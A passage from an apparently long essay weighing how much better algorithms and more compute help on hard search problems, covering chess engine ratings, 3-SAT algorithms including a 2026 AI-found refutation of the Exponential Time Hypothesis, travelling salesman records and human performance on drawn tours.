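Thompson and colleagues compare a Stockfish rating of 3547 in 2021 with the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. That 665-point lead gives the machine an expected score of 98%. On their fitted line, it equals a 560-fold difference in computing power, enough to search about three and a half moves deeper. The 560-fold figure is rough, because an error of 180 points in the rating gap would change it by a factor of more than five, and because programs and people earn their ratings in mostly separate competitions. Still, after centuries of study and competition, the best human players were far from the limit of what is possible in chess.

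For Go, the paper rates AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, at 5135 and the human champion Shin Jinseo at 3800. Its Go ratings come from ranks and handicaps, so converting the difference into odds of winning would be less reliable than in chess.

The straight line cannot continue indefinitely. In matches between copies of Houdini 3, a program from 2013, doubling the number of positions searched per move added about 300 Elo points when the weaker copy searched 2,000 positions, but only 79 when it searched 2 million. This is probably due in part to chess itself, since many experts believe that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. As programs make fewer mistakes, they draw more of their games, and Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale. If perfect play does lead to a draw, there is a limit to what any amount of skill can achieve against a competent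 opponent, which is not true of many tasks outside games.

### Modern software on a 1994 processor

A 2020 experiment separates software from hardware more directly than the regression can. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with a modern program. He had Stockfish 8, a 2016 version with a handwritten evaluation, play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. He simulated slower machines by limiting how many positions the program could search, and used old benchmarks to match each limit to an older processor.

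When slowed to the speed of a 486 processor from 1994, Stockfish 8 played at about 2850, Kasparov's rating. An ordinary desktop computer could therefore have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did, if anyone had known how to write the program. Deep Blue used 480 special-purpose chess chips to examine 200 million positions per second, while Stockfish on a 486 examines a few thousand. A difference that large should lower a program's rating by more than 1,000 Elo points on the line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, but better software made up for all of it.

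Hippke did not run the program on a real 486, and he gave it more memory than such a machine would have had. A follow-up in 2021 produced somewhat different numbers but broadly similar results. He estimated that replacing a 1990s program with a modern one on similar machines was equivalent to having 100 to 1,000 times more computing power. On the fitted line, that equals roughly 480 to 730 points.

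Stockfish has continued to improve. According to its developers, version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at about the same quality. Version 18 then gained up to 46 Elo points over version 17, and version 19 gained up to another 44.

The experiment also shows that software needs a certain amount of computing power to play well. The modern program's advantage shrank on the even slower processors of the 1980s, because a machine that can examine very few positions plays badly whatever method it uses. Leela's network performed worse on old hardware than Stockfish 8 did, and some old machines could not have run a large network at all.

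## 3-SAT: faster algorithms for the worst case

Chess programs do well on the positions that come up in play, but they are not guaranteed to do well on positions composed to defeat them. 3-SAT researchers look for methods that beat brute-force search on every input, including the hardest, so their results are a severe test of the premise that a better method adds little to what an agent can solve.

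### A guest list with four names

3-SAT asks whether values for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, or *clauses*. Each clause gives a value, true or false, for up to three of the variables, and it holds if at least one of them has that value. Suppose a host is deciding which of four people to invite, subject to four clauses:

1. Invite Ann, or invite Bob, or invite Carla.
2. Leave out Ann, or invite Bob, or invite Dev.
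3. Leave out Bob, or leave out Carla, or invite Dev.
4. Leave out Ann, or leave out Carla, or leave out Dev.

There are 2^4 = 16 possible guest lists. Each clause rules out one combination of the three people it names, and the fourth person can be on the list or off it, so each clause removes two lists. Here no two clauses remove the same list, so eight remain. Inviting only Carla works, for example, but inviting everyone breaks clause 4.

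### Branching on a clause

The simplest improvement on brute force skips the one combination in eight that a clause rules out. Clause 1 forbids leaving out Ann, Bob and Carla together, so the search tries only the other seven combinations of those three. It then deletes the clauses that already hold, shortens the others, and moves on to the shortest clause remaining. At worst, each round settles three variables and multiplies the work by seven, so n variables take about 7^(n/3) steps, or 1.913^n. In their MIT lecture notes, *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024) use this method to show that brute force is never necessary for 3-SAT.

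A better method splits the clause into cases. Either Ann comes, or Ann stays away and Bob comes, or both stay away and Carla comes. These cases settle one, two and three variables, respectively. If T(n) is the work for n variables, then T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2) + T(n−3), which grows as 1.839^n.

According to Cook's 2026 blog post *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, Monien and Speckenmeyer lowered the base to the golden ratio, about 1.618, in 1985. They ensured that a clause with only two variables was available at almost every step. Such a clause has two cases instead of three, so the work follows the Fibonacci rule, T(n) = T(n−1) + T(n−2).

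### Random walks

Schöning's method, from 1999, abandons systematic search:

1. Give every variable a random value.
2. If a clause fails, pick one of its variables at random and switch that variable to the other value.
3. Repeat step 2 until every clause holds. After 3n switches without success, start again from step 1.

If nobody is invited, clause 1 fails. Adding Bob or Carla gives an acceptable list, but adding Ann breaks clause 2, so the walk continues.

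We can estimate how long this takes by choosing one solution and counting the variables whose values differ from it. A failed clause contains at least one such variable, so each switch has at least a 1/3 chance of moving closer to the solution. If clauses had only two variables, the chance would be at least 1/2, and the walk would typically reach a solution within about n² steps. With three variables, the walk tends to drift away and reaches a solution only by luck.

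Vassilevska Williams and Williams show that a walk starting h variables away from the solution reaches it with probability roughly (1/2)^h. A random start gets each variable right half the time, so each variable contributes a factor of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, and a round succeeds with probability about (3/4)^n. About (4/3)^n rounds are therefore enough. If the walk could not make any mistakes, the same calculation would give about 1.5^n rounds, so being able to make mistakes and undo them greatly reduces the number of rounds needed.

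### Random orders

PPSZ, named after Paturi, Pudlák, Saks and Zane, gives the 1.307 base in the first section's table. It goes through the variables in random order. If a small set of clauses forces a variable's value, PPSZ uses that value, and otherwise it tosses a coin. Suppose the order is Ann, Carla, Bob, Dev, and after three tosses Ann is invited but Carla and Bob are not. Clause 2 then forces the host to invite Dev, so the list needs three coin tosses instead of four.

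Every coin toss has to come out right, so each variable that is forced instead of guessed doubles the chance of success. Suppose the formula has only one solution. Changing any one variable in that solution must then break some clause, and this clause forces the variable once its other two variables are set correctly. In a random order, a variable comes after two given others a third of the time. Forcing a third of the variables would leave two thirds to guess and give the running time a base of 2^(2/3), or about 1.587.

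PPSZ does better because it can also deduce a variable's value from several clauses together. As it examines larger sets of clauses, the probability that a variable is forced rises to at least 2 − 2 ln 2, about 61%. That leaves about 39 coin tosses per 100 variables, which gives a base of 2^0.386, or about 1.307.

This bound at first covered only formulas with a single solution. *Improving PPSZ for 3-SAT using Critical Variables* (2010) combined PPSZ with another algorithm, but its base for general formulas was still 1.32065. Hertli extended the 1.307 bound to all formulas in 2011. According to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record, every gain since 2005 has been in the fourth decimal place or beyond, which is true only of the single-solution case.

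In July 2026 Jiang and Cai made a still smaller gain, lowering the general base from 1.307031594 to 1.307031578 by analysing PPSZ more closely, without changing it. For someone who can solve instances with 155 variables, the lower base corresponds to a gain of less than a hundred-thousandth of a variable.

### What a lower base buys

The table shows how many variables each method can handle in 2^60 steps, which a thousand machines running a billion steps per second each would finish in about 13 days. It includes only the exponential part of the running time.

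| Method | Base | Variables within 2^60 steps | Variables added by each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2 | 60 | 1 |
| Seven combinations per clause | 1.913 | 64 | 1.07 |
| Three cases per clause | 1.839 | 68 | 1.14 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618 | 86 | 1.4 |
| Schöning | 1.333 | 145 | 2.4 |
| PPSZ | 1.307 | 155 | 2.6 |

Better methods multiplied the solvable size by 2.6, to 155 variables, even for the worst possible formula. Brute force would need a machine about 4 × 10²⁸ times faster to reach that size. The premise that agents differ little in their methods therefore fails here. But once everyone has the best method, each doubling of computing power still adds only 2.6 variables.

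The figures in the table are too high because they leave out the work within each round. In the version that Vassilevska Williams and Williams analyse, Schöning's method runs 10(n+1)(4/3)^n rounds to keep the probability of missing a solution below 1 in 20,000, and each round makes up to 3n switches. At one step per switch, 2^60 steps are enough for only about 100 variables instead of 145. The figure for PPSZ probably drops more, since the algorithm has to examine many sets of clauses before each coin toss. Brute force also has to check the clauses for each candidate, so its true figure is below 60.

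### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

After PPSZ, more than two decades of work hardly lowered the base, which suggested a limit not far below 1.307. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some fixed δ above 0, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. If it is true, no algorithm can get the base below 2^δ, which is above 1. The hypothesis is stronger than the claim that P and NP differ, and researchers used it to derive hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems. In July 2026, Jiang and Cai still assumed that 3-SAT had no subexponential algorithm.

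The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation by one of its models on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic posted another within a day, with a core algorithm that a Claude model had found without human input. Both algorithms solve 3-SAT in

2^O(n log log n / √log n)

steps. The O stands for an unspecified constant multiplier in the exponent. Because √log n eventually outgrows log log n by any factor, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n, which makes the cost subexponential. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists.

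### A dial that splits the problem

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the clearest account of the main idea. It starts with a way of counting solutions. For each setting of the variables, every clause scores 1 if it holds and 0 if it fails. The product of these scores is 1 if the setting is a solution and 0 otherwise, so the sum of the products over all settings is the number of solutions.

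Counting solutions would take much less computation if the problem split into separate parts. Suppose 100 variables formed two groups of 50 and no clause involved both groups. A solver could count the solutions for each group and multiply the two counts, which would take 2 × 2^50 tries instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this because their clauses connect all the variables.

OpenAI's algorithm gets around this by building a family of altered problems, one for each position T of an imaginary dial. At T = 0 the problem is the original one. At certain other positions it splits. Dias and Lima illustrate this with three switches and two clauses, "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings satisfy both clauses, and the method finds that number as follows:

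1. Write 1 for on and 0 for off. In the second clause only, replace switch 2 with a blend: (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3.
2. Work out how the total depends on T. When switch 3 is on, the second clause always holds, and three settings of the other two switches satisfy the first clause. When switch 3 is off, the second clause scores 1 − T if switch 2 is on and 0 if it is off. With switch 2 on, switch 1 can be in either position, which adds 2(1 − T). The total is 3 + 2(1 − T) = 5 − 2T.
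3. Turn the dial to T = 1. The second clause now involves only switch 3, so the problem splits. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, which gives 3 × 1 = 3.
4. Go back along the line. It has a height of 3 at T = 1 and a slope of −2, so its height at T = 0 is 5, the true count.

For a large formula, the total follows a curve of much higher degree, and working out the whole curve directly would take too much computation. The algorithm instead computes the curve's height, slope and further rates of change at several values of T where the problem splits, then uses them to reconstruct the curve and find its value at T = 0.

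In a hard formula, some links remain at every dial position. Clauses may then use a summary of another group, such as how many of its switches are on, and the algorithm goes through every combination of summary values. It must therefore balance the time spent counting within groups, going through the summaries and computing the rates of change. Smaller groups take less time to count but need more summaries. OpenAI's construction keeps all three times well below 2^n as n grows. An appendix to its paper gives a different method, which combines small tables of numbers along a network and achieves the slightly better bound given above.

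### Checked and simplified proofs

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper. The computer confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written, so a person still has to check that the statement expresses the intended claim. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider checked OpenAI's statement and found that it correctly expresses a subexponential bound.

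Simpler proofs soon followed. Lance Fortnow recommends starting with Ryan O'Donnell's in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali both aimed for simplicity rather than the best running time. Kintali proved that for every ε above 0, some algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps, up to a polynomial factor, which is enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary 18-page proof in November that does not depend on the earlier ones.

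### A return that grows very slowly

If a subexponential algorithm runs in time 2^(n/g(n)), where g grows slowly but without bound, each doubling of compute lets it solve instances with about g(n) more variables. For 3-SAT, the premise that each doubling adds only a fixed number of variables is therefore false in the limit.

However, the growth is extremely slow. When a formula has at most a fixed number of clauses per variable, the running time improves to 2^(Cn/√ln n) for some constant C. If C were 1, doubling the compute would add about 3 variables at a size of 1,000, 4 at a million and 14 at 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. If C is larger, these gains are smaller by a factor of C.

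An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would matter much more. A budget of 2^60 steps would then cover 3,600 variables, and doubling it would add 121. But *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) points out that the new algorithms are nowhere near this fast. The refutation leaves open a hypothesis from 1990, which the paper proves equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε above 0. If that is right, the gain from each doubling grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. The paper also shows that most results derived from the refuted hypothesis still hold under this one, with slightly weaker numbers.

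### Sizes at which the new algorithms help

Whether the new algorithms are of any use depends on the constant hidden by the big-O notation, which OpenAI's paper does not give. Szeider used the paper's parameters to work out how large an input must be before its algorithm does anything other than brute force. The better version, from the appendix, does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store a formula that large.

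Even when the algorithm is no longer exhaustive search, its guaranteed running time is at first worse than 2^n. Dias and Lima traced the constants through the proof for formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, and found that C is about 600,000 for hard random formulas of this kind.

The table's thresholds for Anthropic's algorithm come from *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. They are based on a stricter test, which compares the algorithm with the best earlier methods instead of brute force.

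| Algorithm | Threshold | What changes there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, main text | 2^(10 billion) variables | It stops being exhaustive search |
| OpenAI, appendix | 2^131071 variables and clauses | It stops being exhaustive search |
| OpenAI, appendix, limited clauses per variable | At least 2^(1 billion) variables and clauses | Its guarantee can beat 2^n |
| Anthropic, as published, one clause per variable | 2^33858 clauses | It can beat the best earlier methods |
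| Anthropic, improved, one clause per variable | About 2^420 clauses | It can beat the best earlier methods |
| Anthropic, improved, any 3-SAT formula | About 2^(8.6 billion) variables | It can beat the best earlier methods |

More work may not bring the thresholds down to practical sizes, even though the fall from 2^33858 to 2^420 took only days. According to the same analysis, the limit of about 2^6000 variables for 3-SAT in general holds regardless of the algorithm's constants. Getting below that limit would take a different kind of construction, which nobody has found.

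Dias and Lima also found a lower bound on the number of steps the dial method takes in the form described above. It takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some constant c, on random formulas with more than three clauses per variable, and at least 2^(cn^(1/3)) steps even on a simple chain of clauses, which a person could count directly. These bounds do not apply to the version in OpenAI's appendix.

The refutation is mixed evidence for the premise about methods. Specialists had believed for 27 years that no such algorithm existed, so they were further from the theoretical limit than they thought. But in practice, the new algorithms can't solve any formula of realistic size that PPSZ can't. The programs engineers use on large industrial formulas are fast because they exploit structure in the input, not because they have better worst-case guarantees.

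### Which other problems get faster

The new algorithms work for clauses of any fixed length, so some other NP-hard problems become subexponential too. One is the three-colouring problem, whose base fell from 3 to 1.5 in the earlier example. Two yes-or-no variables can record the colour of a point, so a problem with n points needs only 2n variables. Each line between two points becomes a few clauses on four variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) also lists vertex cover and independent set, two problems about selecting points in a network.

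The translation doesn't help when it needs too many variables. Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for subset sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. The best exact method takes roughly 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem and roughly 2^(n/2) for subset sum. Recording the order of n cities, for example, takes about n log n yes-or-no variables, which makes the new bound worse than the existing 2^n. The same problem arises in many network problems where the chosen points have to be connected to one another.

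*Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a speed-up for any computation of t steps that may make a yes-or-no guess at each step and succeeds if some sequence of guesses works. Trying every sequence takes about 2^t rounds, and the paper reduces this to 2^O(t/√log t). The result covers every problem whose answers a computer can check, but t counts the steps needed to guess and check an answer. In the travelling salesman problem, just writing down a route through n cities takes about n log n steps, so the result still gives no improvement there.

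The new algorithms still take far longer than polynomial time, so they also leave the P versus NP question open. According to Computational Complexity, a 3-SAT algorithm would have to run in time 2^(n^o(1)) to make every problem in NP solvable in subexponential time. In that expression, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n.

### Results in the limit and problems of ordinary size

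The refutation is not a practical answer to the argument that intelligence gains little from search. But the hypothesis would not have proved that argument even if it had been true, because it allowed any base above 1, and a base close enough to 1 would give substantial returns. At a base of 1.0001, for example, 2^60 steps would cover about 416,000 variables, and each doubling of the steps would add about 6,900 more.

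The P versus NP question is weak evidence for the same reason. An algorithm for 3-SAT that took n^100 steps would prove that P equals NP, but it would need more than 2^60 steps for a formula with two variables. How much an agent gains from a better method or a larger budget depends on the number of steps needed at the problem sizes it faces, and a theorem about the limit as n grows may give no information about that number.

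## The travelling salesman problem: solved instances and faster hardware

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest route that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. The mathematician William Cook's research group found the shortest walking route through 81,998 bars in South Korea, and proved that no other order of stops would save even a second of the estimated walking time. The number of possible routes is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The group's University of Waterloo web page on the problem, *korea81998*, quotes a Washington Post claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 cities.

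The premise that agents can solve NP-hard tasks only at small sizes looks weak for the travelling salesman problem. But the solved maps are not the hardest possible ones, and the record for the largest has stood since 2006.

### The best worst-case guarantee

The newspaper's figure is about right for brute-force search. There are 21!/2, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁹, different round trips through 22 cities, and a computer checking a billion per second would take about 800 years to check them all.

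In 1962 Richard Bellman and, separately, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a much faster method. The best way to finish a partial route depends on which cities the salesman has visited and where he is now, but not on the order of the earlier visits. So for each set of visited cities and each possible last city, the method keeps only the shortest path. It takes about n² × 2^n steps for n cities. For 22 cities that is 2 billion steps, which take a few seconds.

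Miyamoto (2026) notes in *Faster Quantum Algorithms for TSP and More* that there is still no known method for ordinary computers with a base below 2 on every map. Some special cases are easier. For example, checking whether a network of two-way roads allows a round trip that visits each city once takes about 1.657^n steps. Miyamoto's method, for a quantum computer with a very large memory, has a base of about 1.710 on every map, which would multiply the solvable size by 1.29.

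The best 3-SAT method can handle 155 variables in 2^60 steps. In the same number of steps, the 1962 method could handle only 48 cities, even if a computer could store the shortest paths for hundreds of trillions of sets of cities. Yet George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson of the RAND Corporation had already solved a 49-city problem by hand in 1954.

### Cutting planes and branching

Their approach, which later record-setters extended, is to find a short tour and to prove a *lower bound*, a length that no tour can be shorter than. If the lower bound reaches the length of the best tour found, that tour is the shortest, and nobody has to examine the rest.

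The lower bound comes from an easier version of the problem. Each link between two cities has a value of 1 if the tour uses it and 0 if it doesn't. In a tour, the values of the links at each city add up to two, because the salesman arrives once and leaves once. The easier version keeps this rule but allows values between 0 and 1, such as one half. That makes it a *linear program*, which computers can solve quickly even when it is very large. Every tour obeys the rules of the linear program, so the program's shortest solution can't be longer than the shortest tour.

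Suppose there are six towns in two groups, with A, B and C in one group and D, E and F in the other. Towns in the same group are 1 km apart, and towns in different groups are 10 km apart.

1. The linear program uses the three short links in each group. Every town has two links, and the total is 6 km. This is two separate loops instead of a tour, but it proves that no tour is shorter than 6 km.
2. Every tour has to leave the group A, B, C and come back. Add a rule that the values of the links between the two groups must total at least two. This rule is a *cutting plane*, or cut. It excludes the two loops without excluding any tour.
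3. Solve the linear program again. The link values total six, since each of the six towns needs two and each link serves two towns. At least two of the six must now cost 10 km, so the lower bound rises to 2 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 24 km.
4. The tour A–B–C–D–E–F–A is 24 km long, so it is the shortest. There are 60 possible tours, and the proof needed only one of them.

The linear program's solution can still contain fractions after cuts of this kind. Suppose the map is changed so that roads within a group are 2 km long and the only roads between the groups are A–D, B–E and C–F, each 1 km long. The linear program uses those three roads in full and half of every other road, for a total of 9 km, but the shortest tour is 10 km.

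To close the gap, a solver can *branch*, which means splitting the problem into two subproblems, one with the tours that use the road A–B and one with the tours that don't. The linear program gives a lower bound of 10 km for each, so no tour can be shorter than 10 km. The solver could also add a more elaborate cut based on the fact that a tour crosses between the groups an even number of times, while the fractional solution crosses three times.

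On a large map, the solver repeats these steps many times. It adds cuts while they raise the lower bound quickly, branches when they stop helping, and discards any subproblem whose lower bound rules out a better tour. This last step is pruning, as in chess, and it works best if the solver starts with a very good tour.

Almost every group of cities gives a possible cut of the simple kind, so the number of these cuts also grows as 2^n. The method works because a solver adds only the cuts that the current solution breaks, and on many real maps it needs few of them. The proof described in *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) uses 18,312 cuts, of which only 2,027 are of the simple kind. The cuts alone brought the lower bound to within 0.0007% of the length of the best tour. They also ruled out all but 265,259 of the map's 3.7 billion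 links, and branching then completed the proof. The original computation took more than 136 years of processor time, but a single computer can check the finished proof in about 24 days.

### The largest solved problems

The table lists some of the records. The University of Waterloo's *Optimal Road Trips* describes the first three, Discover (1993) reported the fourth, and the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours* lists the others.

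| Year | Cities | Map |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | 49 | US cities |
| 1970 | 57 | US cities |
| 1977 | 120 | Cities in a German road atlas |
| 1992 | 3,038 | A test problem that several teams raced to solve |
| 2001 | 15,112 | Germany |
| 2004 | 24,978 | Sweden |
| 2006 | 85,900 | Points in a chip design from Bell Laboratories |

The 1954 calculation was slightly easier than a full 49-city problem. Dantzig's team left out seven cities on the shortest route between Washington and Boston, solved the problem for the other 42, and found that the best tour used the Washington–Boston link. The 1977 record was also partly done by hand, with Martin Grötschel looking for cuts on drawings of each solution while an IBM computer solved the linear programs.

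In *On the solution of traveling salesman problems*, Applegate, Bixby and colleagues reported solving a 13,509-city instance and described linear programming as the only known tool for instances of more than several hundred cities. Their program, Concorde, also solved the 85,900-city instance.

More recent work has focused on maps with realistic travel distances or times. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives the following figures. A processor year is one core running for a year.

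| Map | Year solved | Subproblems | Processor years for branching | Processor years in total | Calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 178.7 | 231 | 10 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 200.6 | 250 | 18 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 90.0 | 97 | 6 |
| 40,426 Japanese shops | 2024 | 113,651 | 23.4 | 43 | 2 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 10.2 | 44 | 3 |

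The Korean map has 42% more stops than the Dutch one, but its search needed 182 times fewer subproblems. The team had changed its strategy. It spent much longer finding cuts before branching and tested 16 ways of splitting each subproblem before choosing one. The team asks whether it was just lucky with this map, because the computations take too long to repeat on enough examples to find out.

In July 2026 the Korean tour was still the largest solved problem based on a road map. The largest solved problem of any kind still appears to be the chip design, which the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* listed as the record in 2022.

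### How much faster hardware could have added

The record number of cities solved grew about 1,750-fold between 1954 and 2006. If solving n cities had always taken 2^n steps, a computer ten billion times faster would have added about 33 cities to the original 49.

Replacing the round figure of ten billion with a more generous one changes little. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper, estimates that hardware became about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015, which would add 19 cities for a method that takes 2^n steps. The actual record rose by more than 82,000 cities between 1992 and 2006. Extending that rate of hardware improvement over the 52 years from 1954 to 2006 gives a factor of about 40 trillion, enough for 45 extra cities. To reach 85,900 cities with a method that takes 2^n steps, a computer would have to be faster by a factor with more than 25,000 digits.

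Hardware still mattered, because a faster machine adds more cities when running time grows more slowly with the number of cities, and the comparison shows that cutting planes take far less than 2^n time on these maps. Measuring how much hardware and software each contributed requires changing one while holding the other fixed.

Good measurements of this kind exist for *integer programming*, which means solving linear programs in which some values must be whole numbers. The travelling salesman problem can be written in this form, and general integer-programming software uses the same combination of cuts and branching. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a comparison of successive versions of two commercial programs on 1,892 problems, with the hardware held fixed. The software doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a nearly 700,000-fold speedup.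 The true figure may be higher, because the test stopped each program at a time limit and so understated how slow the early versions were on the hardest problems.

*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* similarly estimates that software improvements alone gave a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015. Software therefore contributed slightly more than hardware, and together they made these programs about 450 billion times faster. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), one new version that added cutting planes and related features was almost ten times faster than its predecessor. Much of the theory behind the cuts had existed for years before programmers used it.

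Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared software and hardware more directly in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran modern programs for satisfiability problems, of which 3-SAT is one kind, on 20-year-old computers, and 20-year-old programs on modern computers. According to the summary in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the two combinations solved similar numbers of problems, so software had improved at least as much as hardware. The test doesn't separate the two perfectly, because programmers write software to suit the machines of their time, and a modern program may lose some of its advantage on an old computer.

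These studies measure speed on particular sets of problems, and speed alone can't explain the travelling salesman records. If running time doubled with each added city, even a 450-billion-fold speedup would add only 39 cities. The larger change was a method whose running time depends on how many cuts and branches a map needs, and the solved maps needed far fewer than the worst case.

The software also seems to have room to improve. Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model proved which solutions were best for three integer-programming problems that had been open for years, taking 11 to 34 minutes on each. The problems came from a standard test library. For one of them, the model proved in 20 minutes that a solution from 2019 was the best possible.

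### Where the problem is still hard

The slow progress since 2006 supports the argument that intelligence gains little from search. The largest solved problem had grown rapidly in size during the 1990s, but it did not grow in the 19 years after 2006, even though computers and software both improved. This may be partly because researchers changed their goals. The chip design was the largest problem in the standard test collection, and they then turned to road maps. The Korean team also needed less than a third of the processor time for a problem nearly as large, although a processor did more computation in a year in 2025 than in 2006.

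The number of cities is also a poor guide to difficulty. In July 2022 the University of Waterloo's *Status of National TSP Instances* still listed two of its 25 national maps as unsolved. The map of China had 71,009 places, and the map of Burma had 33,708, fewer than half as many as the Korean map. The best tours were within about 0.02% and 0.03% of the lower bounds, respectively, but neither had been proved optimal.

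Researchers choose which large maps to attempt, so solving a map of record size doesn't show that they can solve every smaller one. Solving the largest maps also still requires expert judgement. Concorde can solve a map of the 2,141 bars in Daejeon with its default settings, but for all of South Korea, the team had to decide during the computation when to switch between cutting and branching, and which new cuts to try.

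*TSP instances that require exponentially many subtour elimination constraints* (Vercesi and Buchanan, 2026) constructs problems that need an exponential number of the simple cuts from the six-town example. With fewer cuts, the shortest solution splits into separate loops, even if the solver allows no fractions. When the distance from one city to another can differ from the distance back, the number of cuts grows at least as fast as 1.618^n. The paper also presents such problems with straight-line distances on a flat map. Concorde's running time on these grew exponentially, even though the first lower bounds were very close to the lengths of the best tours.

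So the premise about small sizes is true of the worst maps, as far as anyone knows, but not of many maps that come from roads and circuits, where solvers can use cuts to exploit the structure.

### Nearly optimal tours

A heuristic can often find an excellent tour long before anyone can prove how good it is. One successful family of heuristics starts with a complete tour, removes a few links, reconnects the pieces in a shorter way, and repeats this until it finds no further improvements. Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University wrote the leading program of this kind, LKH.

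In the Korean computation, proving the tour optimal took far longer than finding it. Helsgaun received the data on 10 December 2024 and within an hour had a tour 0.09% longer than the shortest possible, a difference of less than four hours in a walk of 178 days. The next day, Helsgaun combined 47 tours to find one that was later proved optimal. The proof took until March 2025 and used most of the 44 processor years.

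Even early heuristics were good on small maps. In 1962 Procter & Gamble offered a $10,000 prize for the shortest tour of 33 US cities. Robert Karg and Gerald Thompson tied for first place with a tour that their computer program found. The tour later proved to be optimal. Their best tour of 57 cities was 12,985 miles long, 30 miles longer than the optimum that Held and Karp established in 1970.

Modern heuristics do better than that on maps more than 30,000 times as large. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 populated places. The best known tour, which Yuichi Nagata found in October 2025, is about 7.5 million km long and at most 0.0471% longer than the shortest possible. A tour of 1.33 billion stars is at most 0.38% longer than the shortest possible.

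The history of the world tour also shows diminishing returns. By June 2003, researchers already had a tour within 0.083% of today's lower bound. In the more than 22 years since, faster computers and better heuristics have shortened it by only 0.036%, and Nagata's latest improvement saved 44 metres. The current tour may be less than 0.0471% longer than the optimal one, because nobody has improved the lower bound since 2007. No future solver, however intelligent, can shorten the tour by more than about 3,500 km of its 7.5 million km.

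Heuristics can come much closer to the shortest tour than worst-case theory guarantees. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reviews the guarantees for maps on which a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a polynomial-time method whose tours are never more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. In 2020 Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan lowered the guaranteed ratio by one part in 10^36. The proven limit on the error is therefore still almost 50% for such maps, although heuristics have achieved an error below 0.05% on a map of the world.

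## People solving hard puzzles: the human baseline

Programs can find a tour of the world's towns that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible. This is a big advantage only if people do much worse. If people are already close to the limit on hard problems, as the third premise of the argument requires, a more intelligent solver can't get far ahead of them. Researchers have measured how well people do by giving volunteers small NP-hard puzzles.

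### Drawing tours by eye

In 1996 James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod asked people to draw the shortest tour they could through a set of dots, with up to five minutes for each set. The 45 people given 10 dots drew tours that averaged 3.8% longer than the shortest possible, and the 20 people given 20 dots drew tours that averaged 6.3% longer (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000, *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*). Tours made by the nearest-neighbour rule, which always goes to the closest unvisited dot, averaged 6.0% and 11.5% longer.

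*Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) extended the range to 120 cities. Forty people each drew one tour at each of 12 sizes. The average excess length over the shortest tour levelled off at about 11% beyond 70 cities. Solving time grew almost linearly, at about 6 seconds plus 1.7 seconds per city. People therefore needed about 23 seconds for 10 cities and three and a half minutes for 120, while the number of possible tours rose from 181,440 to about 3 × 10^196.

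People spend some of that time moving the mouse. When Dry and colleagues subtracted the time people took to trace a finished tour, about 1.1 seconds of thought per city remained. Linear growth and n log n growth fit the times about equally well, and both fit far better than n² growth.

The straight line rules out anything like exhaustive search. It doesn't show that the puzzle gets only proportionally harder, because people could stop whenever they liked, and their tours got worse as the maps grew, up to about 70 cities.

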